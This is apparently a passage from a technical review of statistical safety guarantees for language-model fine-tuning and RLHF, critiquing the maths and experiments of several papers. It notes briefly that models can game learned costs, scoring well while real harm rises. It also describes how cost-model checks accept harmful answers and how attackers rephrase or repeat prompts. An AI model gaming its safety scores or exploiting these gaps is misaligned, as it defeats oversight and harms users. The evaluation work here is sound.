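If training could follow this direction continuously, with exact values of g and its gradient, a model that started within the constraint would never leave it. In practice, training takes steps of size h, and the linear prediction of g after one step is at most (1 − hκ)g. The experiments set κ to 1/h, so the predicted value only has to be at or below zero. A single step can therefore bring the predicted value all the way to zero, leaving no margin for error in the prediction. The robot method RSGF-RL included a quadratic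 term to cover this error.

The optimizer listed for the experiments is AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately and can therefore undo the correction. For example, if raising any of three weights makes the constraint equally worse, a corrected direction that raises two of them by 1 and lowers the third by 3 improves the constraint. Adam's first step changes all three by the same amount, so it raises two, lowers one and makes the constraint worse.

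Each step also estimates g from only ten safety pairs. If the share of all pairs that exceed the threshold is 10%, twice the tolerance, 35% of batches contain no such pair. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can cause violations. They suggest adding a buffer to the estimate but give no formula relating the buffer's size to a confidence level.

#### What the experiments found

The experiments used three open models with 4 to 9 billion weights. The team first trained each one on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half harmful answers and half from an ordinary task. The ordinary tasks were classifying film reviews, sorting news stories and solving school maths problems. To measure harm, they used a separate classifier to score the models' answers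 to 700 new harmful prompts.

The table gives the share of answers that the classifier marked as harmful, with maths as the task.

| Model | Original | Reference | Plain fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 43% | 35% | 64% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 43% | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55% | 79% | 89% | 79% |

The method kept harm close to the reference level in all three models. Two other defences also did, but their models learned less maths. On the film review task, raising the harmful share of the training data from 5% to 50% increased the smaller Qwen model's harm rate from 31% to 34% with the method, and from 43% to 55% with plain fine-tuning.

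These results are useful, but the 5% tolerance limits only how much worse a model gets than its reference model, not how harmful it is overall. The Llama reference model already answered 79% of the prompts harmfully. For two of the three models, training on safe answers had itself raised the harm rate above that of the original model.

As the tolerance ε rose from 1% to 20% on the smaller Qwen model, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. An engineer therefore cannot use ε to set that rate.

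The constraint applies only to the probability of particular safe answers. A specific 100-token refusal might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if that number never changes, almost all of the model's probability can move from other refusals to harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers instead, but leave this to future work.

The 5% bound also covers only the pairs used in training. Fine-tuning adjusts about 19 million weights in the Llama model, so 5,000 pairs are far too few for the scenario theorem to give a bound for new pairs. Testing 59 new pairs without a failure would be enough for ε = 5% at β = 5%, though this would still bound lost probability rather than harm.

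### Certifying the average

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a candidate with a deliberately pessimistic version of the average-cost constraint. They then compute the cost of its answers to m held-out prompts and return the model only if

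mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m ≤ 0.

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on β, which they set to 10%.

The certificate applies to the average score, so it has the same weakness as Safe RLHF. For the model described earlier, with 95% of its answers at −2 and 5% at +30, the scores have a standard deviation of about 7. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin added to the mean is only 0.14, and the model passes about 99% of the time. The certificate is correct because the average is below zero, but one answer in 20 is severely harmful.

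HC-RLHF keeps the expectation constraint. The probability in its guarantee is β, the chance that the test wrongly passes a model, and there is no ε for the share of harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) incorrectly describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a probabilistic guarantee.

The engineer could bound that share by counting how many of the same 4,000 answers had positive scores. If 200 did, the exact binomial bound would be about 5.5% at β = 10%.

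#### How good is the t-test?

The t-test's normal approximation is reasonable for thousands of answers with moderate scores, but it can fail when rare answers have extremely high scores. Suppose one in 4,000 answers scores 5,000 and the rest score −1. The true average is +0.25, so the model should fail. But in 37% of tests with 4,000 answers, none of the high-scoring answers appears and the model passes.

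Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues give as an alternative, avoids this problem but adds a larger, still acceptable margin. For scores known to lie between −50 and 50, the margin is 1.7, compared with 0.2 for the t-test when the standard deviation is 10.

The printed algorithm also contains an error. The theory allows thresholds below zero, but the test always compares the average cost with zero. A team that wanted an average of −12 would have to subtract that threshold from each score before running the test.

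#### Where is zero?

A more basic problem concerns the score itself. The cost model learns from comparisons, using the formula

P(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)).

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged but turn a passing average of −5 into a failing +5. Safe RLHF sets the zero point with extra training terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its data do not determine where zero lies. The test then certifies that the average is below a level that doesn't correspond to any fixed degree of harm.

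#### Results on small models

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In 30 repetitions with the smallest model, the procedure never returned a model whose average cost was above zero. Thirty independent trials without a failure would only just put the failure rate below 10%, and these repetitions were not independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

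In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tested five limits on average cost, from 0 to −12, with one training run at each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Across the three models, between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's answers still scored on the harmful side of zero.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that this may stop being true as people rephrase their requests to avoid detection.

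### "Almost surely safe" answers

Safety constraints can also apply while the model generates an answer. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and chooses among possible continuations of an answer. Each answer has a budget for its total harm, and the state includes the remaining budget, as in ProSh. The method assigns an infinite penalty whenever the budget runs out.

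The main theorem states that if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee only when a policy that never exceeds the budget exists and the algorithm finds the optimum.

The program uses a finite penalty n, which still limits how often an optimal policy exceeds the budget. Suppose the ordinary cost of an answer lies between 0 and c, and some policy always stays within the budget. That policy costs at most c, while one that exceeds the budget with probability p costs at least pn. An optimal policy therefore exceeds the budget with probability at most c/n, so a 1% bound needs a penalty 100 times the highest ordinary cost.

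The program samples several short continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats until the answers are complete. This search does not find an optimal policy. A small network, the critic, estimates the probability that an unfinished answer will stay within the budget. If the estimate is above 50%, the search ranks the continuation by helpfulness alone, so one with a 49% chance of failure can rank above a much safer one. The critic also learned from the original model's answers, not from those the search selects.

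The method checks completed answers directly against the budget, but its search may not find one that passes. Ji and colleagues reported that 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. The theorem guarantees compliance with probability one, but Alpaca-7B exceeded the budget in about 9% of answers. If the Beaver-7B-v3 figure covers all 3,400 test prompts, that model's violation probability on similar prompts is below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

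With Alpaca, if no completed answer passed the check, the program could return a standard refusal whose cost is known to be within the budget, just as a Seldonian algorithm can return no solution. No answer could then exceed the budget, but the program would refuse more often.

Even then, the guarantee would apply to the cost model's score. The experiments use the Safe RLHF cost model both to guide the search and to measure safety, so an unsafe answer that the cost model scores as safe counts as a success.

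### When the score is wrong

An answer can be harmful in two ways: the cost model flags it, or the cost model accepts it by mistake. So

P(harmful) ≤ P(flagged) + P(accepted and harmful).

All of the score-based constraints act on the flagged answers, or on an average of the scores. None of them limits the second term.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence on how large that term can be. They argue that comparisons are a poor way to teach a model what is harmful, because the model has to score one answer as worse even when both are harmless. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it marked a reply about picking a lock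 as unsafe, although the reply only advised the user to call a locksmith or wait.

They trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, then compared the two cost models on answers to 1,000 prompts. People checked the answers each model accepted.

| Answers from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Of these, harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
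| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| New method | New | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| New method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The two cost models disagreed on at least 692 of the 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF. Some of this disagreement may come from where the zero point is set on each scale rather than from how well each scale ranks answers. But for both cost models, 6–9% of the accepted answers were harmful. In the third row, 56 of the 1,000 answers were harmful but accepted. If those answers stayed the same, a constraint that reduced the flagged share to zero would still leave a harm rate of at least 5.6%.

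Training can also increase the second term. Chittepu and colleagues describe how a learned reward can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, and a learned cost can have the same problem. A cost model that is accurate on old answers may therefore not be accurate on answers from a model trained to lower that cost.

#### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also replace the Lagrangian multiplier with a fixed penalty λ on the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. According to their theorem, if rewards are at most R in size, a penalty of R/η keeps an optimal policy's excess at or below η. The printed constant is too small. If the best safe policy earns −R and an unsafe one earns +R with an excess of 1.9η, the unsafe policy scores −0.9R after the penalty, which is higher than the safe policy's −R. Using 2R/η corrects this, because average rewards can differ by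 at most 2R.

The program uses neither constant. The team explains in the paper that they chose a moderate penalty by experiment instead of using R. Although the title includes the word "certifiable", they state that the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer.

One advantage of this score for a guarantee is that it always lies between 0 and 1, so harmless answers cannot offset harmful ones. As with the sigmoid, an average score of 0.05 allows at most 10% of answers to score 0.5 or higher.

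On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98, according to the cost model used to train the new model. The margin was smaller when people compared the two models' answers for harmlessness. The new model won 59% of those comparisons, counting ties as half, on 1,172 prompts that included jailbreaks.

#### Testing with people and with attackers

An engineer can avoid relying on the cost model by having people judge a random sample of the finished model's answers. If they find no harm in any of 299 answers, the 1% bound holds at β = 5% for harm as they judge it. The cost model can still be useful in training.

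Such a test still covers only prompts like those in the sample, while attackers look for prompts that get harmful answers. They can also try the same prompt repeatedly. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 0.1% of the time, a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, and Pandit and colleagues warn that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve.
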